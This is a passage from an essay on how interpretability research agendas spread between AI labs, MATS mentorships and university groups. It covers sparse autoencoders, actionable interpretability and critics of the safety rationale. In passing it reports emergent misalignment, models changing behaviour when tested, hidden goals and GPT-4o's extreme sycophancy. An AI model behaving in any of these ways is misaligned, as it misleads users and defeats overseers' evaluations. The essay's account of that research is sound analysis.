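Individual scholars also changed what they worked on. Adam Karvonen spent his time in Nanda's summer 2024 programme trying to reverse-engineer a small network that plays the board game Othello. He then helped build a set of tests for SAEs. In a later project, Karvonen and his co-authors worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Their method let a model learn to write the insecure code without becoming misaligned.

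That project was another MATS collaboration, led by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, and it shows how closely scholars could follow the new approach. They began with a practical aim, to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading pattern that nobody can remove. Their proxy task was to stop the model from learning the pattern without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they found the parts of the model's activity that represented the unwanted concept and removed them during training.

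Mentors seem to pass on ways of working as well as topics. Lindsey, who also takes MATS scholars, finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result but is wary of relying on them earlier. One of his scholars, Christina Lu, led a project that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team explored for a month or two before it found a pattern of activity associated with that character. Under Nanda's guidelines, the team would have had to review the project after about two weeks. Smith and colleagues think Lindsey's team is able to explore because it is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, where there is plenty to find.

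However, Nanda's scholars could not have studied some of these problems in 2023, no matter who taught them. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers had seen almost no models change their behaviour in response to tests before 2025. Models that reason at length were also new. Some of the change in research priorities therefore came from changes in the models, which would have affected university groups as well.

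### The same turn in university groups

Several university researchers became more practical before DeepMind announced its new approach. In January 2025, *AxBench*, a Stanford-led test of methods for steering a model's answers, showed that simple methods such as prompting did better than SAEs. DeepMind's team was moving away from SAEs at about the same time, so neither group needed the other to discover the problem.

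In July 2025 the ICML conference held a workshop on "actionable interpretability". Its discussions led to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities. They want researchers to judge interpretability partly by whether it helps someone make a decision or change a model. Researchers might only suggest that their results "could inform safety research", or they might specify a change, make it and measure the effect. Orgad and colleagues don't ask every paper to do the latter. Of the workshop's submissions, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who thought the work wasn't actionable enough.

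Orgad and colleagues agree with Smith and colleagues that new methods should be compared with simple ones, but they have wider aims. Besides improving safety, they want to help radiologists find out whether an AI diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, and help engineers design better models. They reject the view, which they attribute to Nanda, Marks and others, that safety is the only practical goal that matters. The demand for practical results was therefore spreading through universities, even where researchers did not adopt the narrower focus on safety.

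These academics had some contact with the labs. One of the 12 authors works at Google DeepMind, and another, Mor Geva, was a visiting researcher at Google in late 2025. Nanda had also been explaining his doubts in public for months. A common funder could also steer the research of labs' trainees and university groups in the same direction without anyone changing jobs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported three of the authors, and two of them, Isabelle Lee and Naomi Saphra, had a grant specifically for technical AI safety research.

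Larger counts of papers also suggest a change across the field. Xue, Zhang and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and named safety as one of the growing subjects (*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, 2026). *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports that publications on AI safety had been increasing since 2016, before Anthropic existed. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and attributes demand for this work to the spread of large language models into areas such as medicine and law.

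These counts don't show why people wrote the papers. Estimates of how many people take the pragmatic approach are also rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 full-time researchers, well above the eight on DeepMind's team, but its examples include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive.

Some university researchers kept working on SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, thought the Stanford test had been unfair to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and SAEs then came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same test. Nobody would have run this experiment if the whole field had followed DeepMind. The result also makes Nanda's decision look a little less obvious, though the SAEs needed extra supervision.

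### Disagreement between labs

The labs also disagree with one another. Four days after DeepMind's announcement, OpenAI's Leo Gao defended the attempt to understand models fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. The fix may work for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. Future AI systems may differ greatly from today's, and Gao thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it stops working.

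He also argued that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanation of them and see how much worse it performs. By the strictest such tests, every existing method scores zero, so there is a lot of room to improve. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it trains special models to do so.

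One commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding was probably impossible. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more reliable. Gao said he was giving only his personal opinion, and his team's leader, Dan Mossing, prefers simple, practical methods. Even so, a student mentored by Gao would probably learn different research priorities from one mentored by Nanda, but much the same concern for safety.

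Another objection is that planning for impact discourages discovery. A reader of Smith and colleagues' post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for before inventing them. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many.

### Academics who question the safety rationale

David Bau, who supervised Marks's postdoc, answered Nanda at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) sorts his group's research by motive. Some of it works like a lie detector, looking for gaps between a model's output and its internal representations. Bau calls this the adversarial view and cites Marks's work at Anthropic on hidden goals as an example. He doesn't think this kind of research is the most important. He cares more about whether people will still understand the world once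 AI does much of their thinking, and he thinks researchers do too little to help people learn from models. Schut and Kim's chess study is one of his favourite examples of research that does help.

Bau's talk mainly defended a third motive, scientific curiosity. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Nine years later Galileo ground his own lenses and pointed a telescope at the sky, where he saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because for the first time people can take apart an intelligence other than an animal's.

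A commenter objected that Galileo already had a serious question in mind, whether the Earth moved around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. This brings him closer to Nanda than the essay's title suggests, since both want curiosity to have some direction, though they still differ about the purpose. Marks left Bau's group for Anthropic and concentrated on the kind of research that Bau ranks lower, so he probably didn't learn that priority from Bau, his academic supervisor.

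Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, was more sceptical about interpretability's value for safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without needing to find a circuit as far as the public knew. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was dangerous, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

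Potts advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety" and mentioned what interpretability could do for linguistics and cognitive science. Smith and colleagues say he influenced their thinking, but they concluded that interpretability researchers should concentrate more on safety. They seem to have accepted his demand for concrete results but not his view of what those results should be for. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 came out less than two months after his essay and is much closer to the success story he wanted.

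Others have different problems to solve. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science?* was written by a researcher who attended the ICML workshop and works on simple models whose calculations people can read directly. One such model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, a correlation that could have been dangerous if a hospital had taken it for cause and effect. The researcher thinks many newcomers care mainly about controlling AI, whereas this older research depends on doctors and other experts who can spot such mistakes. Barez and colleagues also value interpretability as a way to learn from models, and they doubt that current mechanistic methods are enough for the most serious safety problems.

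Some academics reached the safety rationale without any visible help from a lab. Writing as philosophers of science, Kästner and Crook (2024) argued in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this broader understanding. They submitted the article in January 2024, when Nanda's team was starting its year on SAEs, and their argument supports the ambitious research that he later gave up. At Georgia Tech, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 70 works that connect interpretation methods with safety, and complained that earlier surveys had often overlooked the connection. Neither paper rules out earlier conversations with people at labs, but researchers can evidently come to care about safety through philosophy or ordinary computer science.

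### Academic questions inside the labs

Universities have also influenced labs. The clearest example from neuroscience is sparse coding, which Trenton Bricken brought from his doctorate to *Towards Monosemanticity*, although Anthropic was already considering the approach when he arrived.

Cognitive scientists have long asked whether a mind needs an internal model of the world or can rely on learned associations alone. Researchers including Bau, Viégas and Wattenberg tested this with a network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. They found that it represented the board, apparently in a complicated way. In 2023 Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler representation. The network mainly recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white.

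Nanda was therefore working with a Harvard professor on a question from a university group, and his scholars were still studying Othello in the summer of 2024. Smith and colleagues still cite the result as a good example of an unexpected discovery. But they now hold projects on such small, artificial models to a higher standard, so a student who proposed the same study today would find it harder to persuade them. The lab's researchers took up the question through collaboration and moved away from it when their priorities changed.

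The evidence from linguistics is weaker. Michael Hanna's work with Aaron Mueller on ambiguous sentences took up a problem that psychologists of language have studied in people for decades, but the paper on the circuit-tracing library he helped write at Anthropic is about the tool, not grammar. While she worked at DeepMind, Ellie Pavlick kept studying whether models have concepts, a question for linguists as much as for cognitive scientists, but that doesn't show that her colleagues there took it up.

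*What's the Plan?*, presented at ICLR 2026, connects language research with DeepMind's team more directly. Jim Maar and Denis Paperno, a computational linguist, worked with Nanda and his colleague Callum McDougall on how models plan ahead when they write rhymes or answer questions. Speech researchers have asked similar questions about human speakers. But Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that a model can choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, so the immediate inspiration may well have come from another lab.
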